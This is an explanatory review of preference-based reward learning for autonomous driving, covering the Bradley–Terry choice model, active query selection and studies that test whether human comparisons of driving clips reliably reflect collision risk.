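# Reliability of human comparisons of driving trajectories for judging collision risk

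## Learning what good driving is from pairs of clips

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what people want from it by repeatedly showing them two examples of its behaviour and asking which is better. For a self-driving car, the examples are clips, which are short films or animations of a car handling the same piece of road in two different ways. A program uses many of these choices to work out a scoring rule that would account for them, and developers then build a driving system to score as highly as possible under that rule. The people who choose, called raters, may be crowd workers, trained labellers or driving experts.

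The scoring rule will determine how the car behaves, so developers want it to penalise crashes adequately. The raters' picks may not be enough to produce such a rule. Raters were asked which clip was better, not which was more likely to end in a collision, and people prefer one clip to another for many reasons.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains that when developers write a simple scoring rule by hand, it tends to capture the intended behaviour only roughly, and a system trained on it often scores well without doing what they wanted.

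Researchers could also record people driving and have a program infer what the drivers were aiming for. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives several reasons to distrust such demonstrations, including that people's habits and biases pull their actions away from what they value. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, cite earlier work by Basu and colleagues in which people tended to prefer a car that drove more timidly than they did. People therefore may not want to ride in a car that copies their own driving, even if the copy is perfect.

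Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) note in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people also find it hard to say how much reward a trajectory should get, and hard to demonstrate some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones. Someone scoring a lane change out of 100 must first decide what the scores mean, but can usually say which of two lane changes was better without doing so.

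People can compare short clips quickly. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games, and the contractors answered every three to five seconds on average. Most of the tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated car learned to keep pace with the traffic around it, a behaviour that had no obvious formula.

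However, each answer provides very little information, at most one bit according to Bıyık and colleagues. Many researchers therefore have the program choose the next pair so that it learns as much as possible from the answer (active query selection).

These comparisons are still used, but people no longer always make them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the typical problem as choosing the most appropriate of several feasible trajectories. It covers VL-DPO, which reduces the need for human labelling by having a vision-language model produce the preferred and rejected examples. It also covers DriveDPO, which combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, because behaviour that resembles human driving can still be unsafe.

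### From choices to a score

A trajectory is the path of a car over time, including its speed at each moment. To score one, a program first reduces it to features, which are measured properties such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven features for a simulated car: closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road's edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not driving backwards. A reward function is a formula that turns the features into a single score, R. In its simplest form, it multiplies each feature by a weight that the program has to learn, then adds up the results.

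It learns them from pairwise queries. Each query shows a rater two trajectories through the same scene, A and B, and asks which is better. Linking the answer to the scores takes a model of how people choose, and the usual one is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, the gap between two clips' rewards gives the chance that a rater picks one over the other. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to give the chance that one beats the other. When the rationality coefficient, β, is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either clip. As β grows, the rater almost always picks the clip with the higher reward.

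For example, a car passes a cyclist at 10 metres per second with a gap of 2 metres in clip A, and at 15 metres per second with a gap of half a metre in clip B. If the true reward is 0.1 for each metre per second of speed plus 1 for each metre of gap, then R(A) = 1 + 2 = 3 and R(B) = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, a difference of 1. With β = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), so about 73% of answers should favour A. With β = 3, the figure is 95%.

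Given that 73 of 100 raters chose clip A, the program looks for weights that make this result likely. The car in clip A drives 5 metres per second slower than the car in the other clip but keeps a gap 1.5 metres larger, so each vote for A is some evidence that raters value the extra gap more than the lost speed. Thousands of votes on different trade-offs narrow down the weights.

Comparisons can't determine everything about the rewards. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward difference, so a large gap judged by sloppy raters and a small gap judged by careful ones can produce identical data. Adding 10 to every reward also doesn't change the predicted choices. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the Bradley–Terry model, makes the related point that comparisons fix only the relative order of clips, not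 the reward at each moment. This matters a lot for safety, because a rater who picks the less alarming of two alarming clips hasn't endorsed either one.

The fitted R measures whatever the raters' choices follow. If they choose by comfort, R will measure comfort, and the mathematics will work just as well.

### Risk, and the look of risk

Collision risk is the chance that a way of driving ends in a collision, combined with how much harm the collision would do. It depends on every occasion when a car might drive that way. A single clip shows only one of these occasions, and nearly all of them end without a collision.

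Traffic engineers have faced this difficulty for decades. Crashes are rare and random, as *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) points out, and crash reports leave out much of what the road users did beforehand. So engineers study near misses, in which only late action or luck prevented a collision. The 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars, used a stricter test, counting an encounter as a near-crash only if someone had to steer, brake or accelerate at close to the vehicle's limit.

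Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed measuring closeness by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or course. A car 20 metres behind a stationary van and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, describe an early Swedish version that classed an encounter at an urban junction as serious if less than 1.5 seconds remained when somebody began to take evasive action. Even for these serious encounters, the estimated crash rate was on the order of one in 100,000.

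Time to collision is a useful but incomplete measure. If the car approaches the van at 30 metres per second from 60 metres away, the time to collision is again 2 seconds. But stopping short of the van now takes braking of 7.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.5, which is close to the most a car can manage on a dry road, and a crash would be far worse. The Swedish researchers encountered this problem when they moved from urban junctions to rural ones, and eventually included closing speed in their measure of severity. Time to collision also misses the danger of following too closely. A car two metres behind a lorry at the same speed has no finite time to collision, but few people would call that safe.

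Davis and colleagues point out that calling something a near miss is a claim about what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. How many near misses turn into crashes depends on how well the people involved can brake or swerve, so the same gap in a clip can mean different risks with different drivers.

Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation looks or feels to a person. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, treat it as the user's own assessment and not as a physical quantity. They collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched short clips of scripted motorway encounters and scored the most dangerous moment in each. Their analysis suggests that a clip with a brief fright can get a similar score to one with a long stretch of moderate unease. *Predicting Driver's Perceived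 Risk* (2025) warns that perceived risk can also differ from actual risk, particularly in automated cars, because their behaviour is imperfect and hard for the person inside to read.

### When everybody agrees and everybody is wrong

Judgements are reliable when different raters give the same answer, or one rater gives the same answer on different days. They are valid when they track what they are meant to measure, which here is collision risk. Developers can check reliability from the answers alone, but they need independent evidence of which trajectory was riskier to check validity.

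Raters can all prefer the same clip and still be wrong about which is riskier. For example, two clips might each show a car turning across oncoming traffic. In one, the oncoming vehicle is a distant lorry, five seconds from the junction, and in the other it is a nearer motorcycle, three seconds away. All else being equal, turning in front of the motorcycle leaves less room for error, but all of a hundred raters might prefer that clip because the lorry looks as if it will reach the junction first.

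The Association for Psychological Science's *Crash! Collisions in the Mind's Eye* describes experiments by DeLucia and others with computer-generated objects, in which volunteers consistently said the larger object would arrive first when the smaller one actually would. The article suggests that drivers may turn too late in front of motorcycles because of the same illusion.

Practice does not always correct errors of this sort. Wessels, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, put 20 people at a virtual roadside, showed them an approaching car, hid it, and asked them to press a button when it would have reached them. Some of the cars were speeding up, but participants judged them as if they were travelling at a steady speed. If a car is doing 28 km/h when it vanishes and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, as in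 the experiment, a person who ignores the acceleration will expect it to arrive in about 4.2 seconds when it is really 3 seconds away. Participants were then told after every trial how far off they had been. Their average error fell from 1.08 to 0.57 seconds, but only because they began to press earlier for distant cars, whether or not the cars were accelerating. They still could not tell the accelerating cars from the steady ones. Estimating arrival times from the roadside is a different task from comparing two clips, but a rater who has to judge whether a car pulled out too late needs much the same skill.

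The choice model cannot correct a mistake that all raters share. The parameter β accounts for some random errors, and Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice. Random errors go in both directions, so they average out as the data grow. But the formula accounts for error only through disagreement. If all raters misjudge a pair of clips in the same way, the program treats their agreement as a strong preference and fits a large reward difference with the wrong sign.

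### Four steps from "preferred" to "safer"

To get from "raters preferred this driving" to "this driving is less likely to end in a crash", four things have to hold:

1. The clip shows the difference in collision risk between the two trajectories.
2. The rater notices that difference.
3. The rater lets it decide the choice.
4. The learning method turns the choices into the right penalty for risk.

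If any one of them fails, the preferred driving may still be safer, but the preference is no longer a reason to think so.

For the seven-feature study, the researchers generated 7,000 queries from 19 "plausible" reward functions, after discarding others such as those that rewarded the car for crashing. This sensibly avoided wasting raters' time, but it probably also meant that raters saw few clips of very bad driving and had few chances to reject it.

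In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, observers judging approaching vehicles from the side of a simulated road could tell two speeds apart only when they differed by about 18 km/h, and two arrival times only when they differed by about 0.74 seconds, roughly a quarter of the arrival time. In *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, viewers also misjudged the playback speed of real-life footage, most often thinking it was slower than it was.

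Raters may also see the danger but give priority to something else. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), ten people each answered 150 queries in a simple driving simulator. Eight ended up with preferences that resembled normal driving. Of the remaining two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second mistook some collisions for near misses and considered them acceptable if the car kept its speed.

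Finally, even if raters see the danger and choose accordingly, the program can learn only what its features can represent. The seven features above include distance to other cars and speed, but not time to collision. A weighted sum of distance and speed gives closeness the same penalty whether the car is moving slowly or approaching the vehicle in front fast. No set of weights will fix that, and mistaken answers can also move the weights away from the right values.

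## Driving-simulator experiments with actively chosen comparisons

Active query selection for driving began with a few simulator experiments that researchers at Berkeley and Stanford ran from 2017 onwards. Few people took part, and most clips showed just two cars on a road, drawn from above. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a program could learn someone's preferences from a small number of answers, and collision risk was only one of several preferences.

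### How the program chooses a pair

Sadigh and colleagues used the simplest form of reward function, a weighted sum of features. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a dissertation with a chapter on the same method, lists five features: closeness to the road's edges, keeping within a lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. The last feature is highest at the other car's centre and falls off smoothly, more slowly along the car's length than across its width, so a car directly behind counts as closer than one the same distance to the side.

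The program starts by assigning equal probability to every set of weights up to a certain overall size. This limit loses little, because doubling every weight doesn't change which of two clips scores higher.

Each query has a scenario, made up of the starting positions and everything the other car does. Both clips share it, so they differ only in how the rated car drives. When the rater answers, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights, w, by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. Weights that fit the answer badly lose most of their probability. The total lost, before the program rescales what is left, is the volume removed. If the rater picks A, it is

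1 − E[P(A preferred | w)],

where E means the average over the current belief. The program can't know the answer beforehand, so it looks for the pair whose less informative answer would still remove as much as possible:

maximise min{1 − E[P(A preferred | w)], 1 − E[P(B preferred | w)]}.

The two probabilities add up to one, so this means looking for a pair for which the program calculates that both answers are equally likely.

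Sadigh and colleagues' program builds each pair from scratch instead of picking from a library of ready-made clips. It treats the starting positions and the cars' controls as adjustable numbers. It draws a sample of weights from its belief, uses the sample to estimate how much volume a pair would remove, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to raise that estimate while keeping the cars within the simulator's physics. Then it shows the pair, updates its belief and starts again.

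Sadigh also proves that choosing one pair at a time removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, provided the program may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% of that volume, this means about three times as many questions. The proof assumes that people make mistakes exactly as the choice formula predicts, and it ignores errors from sampling and from searches that find only a mediocre pair. Even when the proof's assumptions hold, it guarantees only how quickly the program narrows down the weights, and the resulting weights may still be dangerous.

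### One answer, worked through

Suppose there are only two features, distance to the other car and speed, both scaled so that higher is better. There are two candidate sets of weights: (2, 1), which gives distance more weight, and (1, 2), which gives speed more weight. The program assigns them equal probability. Clip A scores 0.9 for distance and 0.4 for speed, and clip B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Under (2, 1), the weighted total is 2.2 for clip A and 1.9 for clip B. Under (1, 2), the totals are 1.7 and 2.3.

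The rater picks A. If the rationality coefficient β is 1.6, someone with weights (2, 1) would pick A about 62% of the time, and someone with weights (1, 2) about 28% of the time. The probability the program assigns to (2, 1) therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.62/(0.62 + 0.28), or 0.69. If β is 5.65, the two chances are 84% and 3%, and the probability rises to 0.96. At the lower β, it would take four such answers in a row to reach 0.96.

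The researchers have to assume or estimate β, and if their value is too high, a rater's mistake shifts the program's estimate of the weights too far. If a rater with weights (2, 1) picks B by mistake, the probability the program assigns to those weights falls to 0.35 at β = 1.6 but to 0.14 at β = 5.65.

### Simulated raters, then real ones

To test the method, Sadigh first replaced the rater with a program that answered according to a hidden set of weights. The score was the average cosine of the angle between the learned and hidden weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way. After 200 questions, the learned weights were close to the hidden ones. The method did significantly better than both a version that didn't optimise its questions and one that searched a fixed set of questions.

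This is a good test of whether the program recovers a preference, but it doesn't test safety, because recovering a hidden reward function that favoured tailgating would also have counted as a success.

In the study with real users, each person answered ten queries. The program started from a preset estimate of the weights and adjusted it for each user. Because the users' true weights were unknown, users watched driving produced by the learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights, and rated each on a seven-point scale. They tended to prefer the driving from the learned weights. The learned weights were also very similar for most users, which Sadigh attributed to the limits of the features and the simulator. The shared starting estimate may have contributed too, because ten answers leave limited room to move away from it.

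So success with real users meant that they liked the result. Sadigh's example of a comparison question is whether one trajectory is "more safe or less safe" than another, but the driving experiment's stated goal was to learn people's preferred reward function.

A later chapter of the dissertation does examine collisions. In it, a self-driving car plans its movements by assuming that a nearby human driver is maximising a learned reward function. Sadigh searched for the worst thing the driver could do if that function was slightly wrong. In a lane-change scene, the driver could break the safety requirement only once the error in the learned function reached 0.11. At an intersection, an error of 0.025 was enough, and at 0.05 the cars collided.

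Sadigh collected 100 comparisons to estimate how large an error to expect, and chose a bound of 0.1. An error that large would leave the lane change safe but not the intersection. A reward function can therefore be close to a person's preferences overall and still be wrong enough to allow a crash in a particular scene.

### Where the β estimates come from

The two values of β in the worked example come from *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the seven-feature study. Raters chose between two clips in both versions of its method, and in one version they also named the feature most responsible for their choice.

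The researchers made the queries by combining their 19 reward functions with 40 environments, each consisting of a starting position and a path for one other car. Every clip showed the best possible driving under one of the functions, so raters were in effect comparing reward functions. Because the researchers had already discarded the crash-seeking functions, the estimates describe how consistently people choose between cars that all drive more or less sensibly. A person's β could be higher or lower for a choice between a close pass and a collision.

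To estimate β, the researchers ran a pilot with a few users. They first estimated each user's weights, then asked new queries in other environments and calculated which β would make the answers most likely. β averaged 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when raters also named a feature. If two clips' rewards differ by 1, a rater would choose the lower-scoring clip 17% of the time with a β of 1.6 and about 0.4% of the time with a β of 5.65.

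The gap surprised the researchers, who warned that the two versions had also chosen different pairs. The version with feature questions favoured clips that differed in very few features, because the rater's explanation was then more useful, and such clips may be easier to compare. Most users felt that the feature questions had helped them (an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale), but it is unclear from the pilot whether the gap arose because naming a feature made people more careful or because the pairs were easier.

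If the pairs were responsible, treating β as a property of the rater is slightly wrong. In the choice formula, how hard a question is depends only on the difference in total reward, whether the two clips differ in one feature or in all seven. But a person can probably spot that one car is a bit faster when everything else is the same, and may struggle when the faster car is also further left, closer to the lorry and pointing in a slightly different direction.

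The researchers compared each user's answers with that user's own estimated preferences, so neither figure measures how well people recognise danger. Someone who always prefers to see a car squeeze through small gaps would get a high β.

The main study had the same limitation. Ten students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 queries of each kind, and the program learned two reward functions for each student. The students then compared the driving that their two functions produced in ten new environments, and preferred the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated that driving higher for having the right combination of safety and efficiency. This rating was the closest the study came to measuring collision risk, but the raters were the same people who had supplied the training answers. Students who had misjudged a gap or a closing speed when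 answering the queries would probably have done so again when rating the driving, so it would have looked fine to them.

### Faster questions and easier questions

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* reports that the original method, which built each pair of trajectories from scratch, took an average of 79 seconds per driving query. The study's faster method chose ten queries at a time from 500,000 sampled pairs, which cut the average to about five seconds. For 150 queries, that reduces the computing time from more than three hours to about 14 minutes. Because a good query tends to have thousands of near-copies, the program repeatedly found the two most similar queries on its shortlist and discarded the less informative one, until ten were left.

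The researchers found that 70 queries were enough for "safe and sensible driving" in the one scene they tested. The car's speed was fixed and the program could only steer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the program had learned to slow down for danger.

Volume removal had a more basic flaw. It favored questions with even odds on the answer, whether the odds were even because the rater's preferences were unknown or because the rater couldn't tell the clips apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that the highest-scoring query under volume removal shows the same clip twice. In the worked example, with β = 1.6, the pair of clips is guaranteed to remove 0.45 of the belief, while two identical clips would remove 0.5 and provide no information about the rater's preferences. The method worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on another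 pair before reaching this optimum.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which subtracts the rater's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is the entropy of the answer in bits, which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the rater's answer. The second measures how unsure the rater would be, averaged over the weights they might have. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. The pair in the worked example scores about 0.09 bits if β is 1.6, and 0.57 if it is 5.65. Users reported that the resulting questions were easier, and the program learned faster.

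For judging collision risk, easier questions have drawbacks as well as benefits. The program estimates how easy a question is from its features and the choice formula. Suppose one car passes a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare and another with 50. A smooth distance feature may give the two nearly the same score, so the program would predict that a person's answer will be close to a coin flip and look for an easier question. Unless it already gave distance a very large weight, it would skip the comparison that someone studying near misses would want to ask.

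### A learned feature

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, addressed the problem of users all ending up with nearly the same weights. They kept four hand-written features and added a fifth that a small neural network learned from each person's answers. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen queries and then a standard set of 75 reserved for testing.

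The researchers measured success by how accurately they could predict the answers to the 75 test queries. Adding the learned feature improved the predictions by 2% to 21% for every driver but one. They also generated the car's best trajectory under each driver's reward function and checked it by eye. With the learned feature, all but one of the 15 trajectories stayed on the road and avoided the other car. The exception was the trajectory for the driver whose predictions hadn't improved.

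That check focused more on collisions than the earlier user studies did, but it covered only one situation. In every clip, the other car moved from the right-hand lane into the middle lane in exactly the same way.

For one driver, the learned feature fell sharply near the other car, as one would hope, but it fell equally in front and behind. The network's only input was the distance between the cars, which doesn't show which car is ahead. Katz and colleagues then added an input that is essentially time to collision, the gap along the road divided by the difference in speed, with a sign showing whether the gap was growing or shrinking. The symmetry disappeared, and the feature showed that the driver preferred being ahead of the other car to being behind it. The added input didn't have the same effect for every driver. Still, this case suggests that some apparent indifference to risk in a learned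 reward function comes from the program's inputs rather than from the rater.

### Which dangers the raters saw

Raters in these experiments saw crashes. Katz and colleagues show a query, chosen by information gain, in which the car repeatedly hits another car in one clip and drives off the road and starts going backwards in the other. The answer would help the program estimate the relative weights of collisions and road edges. But neither clip looks like competent driving, so the researchers stopped using such queries. They switched to clips that each showed the best driving under some likely set of weights, as in the seven-feature study. As a result, the clips are realistic and most are reasonably safe.

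Near misses fall between these extremes, and no study set out to test them. They came up once, incidentally, when one user in the batch study mistook some collisions for near misses. This is only one person, but it suggests a bird's-eye animation can leave a viewer unsure whether two cars touched. A proper test would need pairs of trajectories that match in speed, lane position and smoothness and differ only in how narrowly the car avoids a collision, along with an independent measure of the risk. Active selection isn't designed to produce such pairs, because it selects pairs based on uncertainty about the weights rather than danger.

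Sadigh and colleagues modelled driving as a fully observable system, in which the position and movement of every road user are known, so there were no hidden hazards. The rater sees the whole scene from above and nobody can step out from behind a van, so a car that slows down near a parked van would look slow rather than cautious.

Sadigh argues that the method is well suited to rare situations. A program that builds its own scenes can present a choice between two bad outcomes, which recordings of ordinary driving rarely contain. This is an advantage over collecting data on the road, but it also means that raters see unusual events far more often than a driver would, and they know that each pair deserves a careful look. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether someone working through hundreds of uneventful clips would notice the one that matters.

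### What has followed since

Later studies kept much of this method but changed when the questions are asked and who answers them. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had a simulated car ask its questions during the drive. For example, a car stuck behind slower traffic on a crowded motorway might ask whether to brake or to overtake on the right. It asked only when the answer was likely to improve the rest of the drive by more than a set amount.

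Myers and colleagues argue that bothering a person is worth it to avoid an accident. In their study with 22 people, they measured how well the car kept to each person's stated speed and lane, how many questions it asked, and how people rated it, but the results don't include a count of collisions. The car's average speed differed by about 8% from what people had asked for, compared with 11% and 15% for two simpler ways of choosing questions. The researchers assumed that people answer instantly, and acknowledged that this may not work on city streets, where the car has to respond quickly.

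*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) updates a belief over weights after each comparison, much as Sadigh and colleagues did, but without human raters. The program chooses the trip with the higher average emotion score, on the assumption that the passenger would prefer it, and the passengers in the experiments are simulated. If a trip ends in a collision, the program scales up its accumulated penalties to the length of a normal trip before comparing it with another. Otherwise, an early crash would have a low total because the trip was so short. But the preferred trip is still the one with the higher average emotion score.

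Other developers have dropped the explicit reward function. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that current preference methods usually adjust the driving system directly from the preferred and rejected trajectories. One of them, CSN, learns from rankings of several trajectories at once. According to the survey, the results depend critically on how informative the chosen pairs are and how well the comparisons reflect what people really prefer. Volume removal and information gain were meant to make the chosen pairs more informative.

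*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also uses raters' reasons, but adds a ranking of the possible reasons by severity. The rater names the most serious reason for each choice. If either clip contains a car crash, the crash alone determines how strongly the answer counts, whatever the rater thought of the car's speed. A near miss does not get this priority unless the developers add it to the ranking and the rater recognises it.

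## Agreement between raters and correct judgement of risk

Most of the simulator studies had between ten and twenty-odd raters, too few to show how often people agree about the same pair of clips. Motional, a self-driving car company, collected enough answers to measure this. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) reports 40,560 choices by 65 raters across 1,682 pairs of clips, an average of 24 per pair.

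The researchers made 576 trajectories for 92 traffic scenarios, several through the same traffic in each scenario, and rendered each trajectory as a 3D animated clip. Much of the driving was flawed. The car broke an average of four of the researchers' 14 driving rules per clip, and about 14% of the pairs included a collision.

The raters found the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They needed at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and a good record on earlier jobs, and they had to pass a test of easy pairs of clips. For each pair, they had to pick the clip with the more reasonable driving, a standard that covers more than risk.

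### How often the raters agreed

Helou and colleagues measured agreement on a pair as

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters who chose each clip. If everyone chooses the same clip, a is 1, and if the raters split evenly, it is 0. On one pair, ten of 14 raters chose the same clip, so a was (10 − 4)/14, or 0.43.

| Agreement (a) | Share of raters in the majority | Number of pairs |
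|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 |

On 45% of the pairs, more than 90% of raters chose the same clip. The 180 pairs with the lowest agreement show little sign of a shared preference, because 14 raters choosing at random would reach an agreement of 0.21 on average.

### What the 84.1% measures

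The researchers also wanted to test models that predict which clip people prefer, so they needed a correct answer for each pair. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the raters' choices to score each clip, and labelled the higher-scoring clip in each pair as correct. The median rater agreed with these labels 84.1% of the time.

The 84% figure measures how often raters agreed with labels made by pooling their own votes, not how often they judged driving correctly. If all 65 raters had preferred the more dangerous clip in every pair, every rater would still have scored 100%.

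The 84.1% figure is a second measure of how much raters agree, not of whether they judge risk correctly. The agreement table alone gives almost the same number. Taking the middle of each band, the average majority is about 83% of raters, so a typical rater will match the majority about 83% of the time.

Helou and colleagues studied preferences, and they point out that there is no objectively best way to drive. That is reasonable when the choice is between a slightly slow car and a slightly pushy one, but less so when one of the cars hits somebody. The researchers acknowledge that raters couldn't always tell from the animations whether a collision had occurred, and that this made the answers worse. They also note that people find it hard to judge speed from a simulation.

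### Two accurate models and a pedestrian

The study's models predicted the labels from how badly each trajectory broke the 14 rules. Logistic regression, which adds up the weighted violations, was right on 79.1% of pairs. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, was right on 82.3%, close to the median rater, and on 93.3% of the pairs raters agreed on most.

In one pair, the car hit a vehicle in one clip and a pedestrian in the other. Twenty-nine of 34 raters chose the clip with the vehicle collision, while both models chose the one with the pedestrian collision.

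A model can make this mistake and still have a high accuracy, because every pair counts the same. Choosing the pedestrian collision lowers its accuracy by one pair in 1,682, as much as misjudging a slightly untidy lane change. The researchers also tested a rulebook, a prioritized list of rules that experts had written without seeing the data. It put avoiding pedestrians first, so it chose the vehicle collision. Its overall accuracy was 78.4%, with a small decision tree deciding the pairs that the rules did not settle. The rulebook was the least accurate of the three models but the only one to get this pair right. The raters had mostly chosen well in this case, so the other two models' failure differs from that of a model fitted to mistaken choices.

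Helou and colleagues also used the raters' choices to question the experts' rules. In one pair of trajectories, the car either changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian beside the road or stayed in its lane and passed closer. All 14 raters preferred staying in the lane, and the researchers suggested that the clearance rule might be too strict. In another pair, 33 of 34 raters preferred a slow car to a much faster one, although the slow car broke the rule on clearance from pedestrians in the road more seriously. The researchers suggested that this rule should depend more on speed.

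Physics supports the second suggestion, since a faster car takes longer to stop and hits with more force. The first is harder to assess because the 14 raters may have sensibly ignored a pedestrian who was never going to step out, or they may all have underestimated how often pedestrians step out.

### Errors that look like differences of taste

Researchers can identify some wrong answers by scripting a collision into one of the clips. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, showed 21 people seven pairs of trajectories in bird's-eye view. In three pairs, one of the trajectories hit another road user. All 21 people rejected the trajectory that hit a car, and 20 rejected the one that hit a pedestrian. But in the last pair, seven of the 20 people who answered chose the trajectory that hit a cyclist. The researchers think this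 was probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the drawing.

Across all seven pairs, 84.9% of the votes matched a ranking that gave priority to avoiding collisions and staying off pavements. This is almost the same as in the Reasonable Crowd, but Pohl and colleagues computed their ranking from the positions of the car and the objects around it, without using the votes. The three collision pairs were easy questions about stationary road users, yet only 54 of 62 votes (87%) went to the trajectory without a collision.

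Agreement on the cyclist pair was 0.3 by Helou and colleagues' formula. On each of two other pairs, the vote split 15 to 6, an agreement of 0.43. Both trajectories in those pairs were safe, and the question was which one ended closer to the destination. Someone who saw only the votes would probably attribute the disagreement on all three pairs to personal preference.

That is a reason to be careful about discarding disputed pairs. *DriveJudge* (2026) describes removing pairs without a clear human preference from an earlier dataset, DriveCritic, to make a "cleaner" benchmark. Little is lost by dropping the pair in its example, where one car creeps forward and the other stays still, both safely, but a filter based only on disagreement would also drop the pair with the cyclist.

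Filtering out scenes can also make results look much better. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict their raters' answers. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 100% after they removed the scenes on which the raters disagreed.

Raters in this study were asked directly whether a driving system's trajectory added any threat compared with an expert driver's. Three of the project's own researchers gave overlapping answers on 79% of the scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two raters from outside the project agreed less, and had trouble telling how the car would move when its path was drawn over camera images.

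Two of the three researchers were also inconsistent at first, but improved after the team added more worked examples to the instructions. This is good evidence that people can learn to apply a definition of danger consistently. However, whoever writes the examples also decides much of what the raters will agree on. If the examples leave out a type of hazard, well-trained raters may all overlook it.

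Sun and colleagues then compared their labels with Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, which is also based on human ratings. According to the new labels, 40% of the trajectories in the score's top band added a threat. In one scene, the trajectory with a perfect score failed to give way to a cyclist, although the expert driver had given way. The disagreement arises partly because Waymo's score for a new trajectory depends largely on its distance from a few rated ones. Still, developers would reach different conclusions about the same driving depending on which set of human judgements they used, and neither set has been compared with crashes.

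### Consistent ratings that missed the intersections

In *What's the Risk?*, Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014) compared human ratings with an outside measure. In a simulator, 69 drivers watched films of rural New Zealand roads, taken from the driver's position, and turned a small wheel to show how safe or unsafe they felt from moment to moment. The outside measure was an engineering score for each 100 metres of road, based on features that affect crashes, such as bends, lane width, roadside objects and intersections.

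The ratings were very consistent. For stretches of road that appeared twice, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was about 0.9 between the two viewings. But across 77 places, the correlation between the average rating and the engineering score was only 0.08. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers left out the 20 intersections.

The drivers judged the risk on most of the road well but almost completely missed the danger of intersections. They also underrated the risk from ditches and roadside poles and overrated the risk from bends and narrow lanes. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of ten people watching the films. None of them fixed their gaze on a prominent ditch in one clip.

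The films may have made the intersections look safer than they were, because each showed a single pass with as little other traffic as possible. The engineering score, which comes from a formula, may also give intersections too much weight. But even if the true correlation is higher than 0.08, the consistency of the ratings did not reveal the problem with a quarter of the places.

### What a correct answer could be checked against

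Crash records can be a misleading standard for judging risk ratings, since a rater could be right that a bend is dangerous even if no one has crashed there. Charlton and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Watts and Quimby in which 60 drivers rated the risk along a 16-mile rural route. The drivers' ratings correlated at 0.37 with a risk figure based on crash data. The five places they rated most dangerous had no history of crashes, possibly because drivers who felt in danger there took more care.

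Records of individual crashes provide more detail. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, used them to build pairwise comparisons without any raters. They made three kinds of pair and assumed that the riskier moment was:

- the later of two moments in the run-up to the same crash or near-crash;
- a moment from a crash or near-crash sequence, when the other came from uneventful driving;
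- a moment that the researchers had altered to make it more dangerous, for example by shrinking the gap or raising the closing speed.

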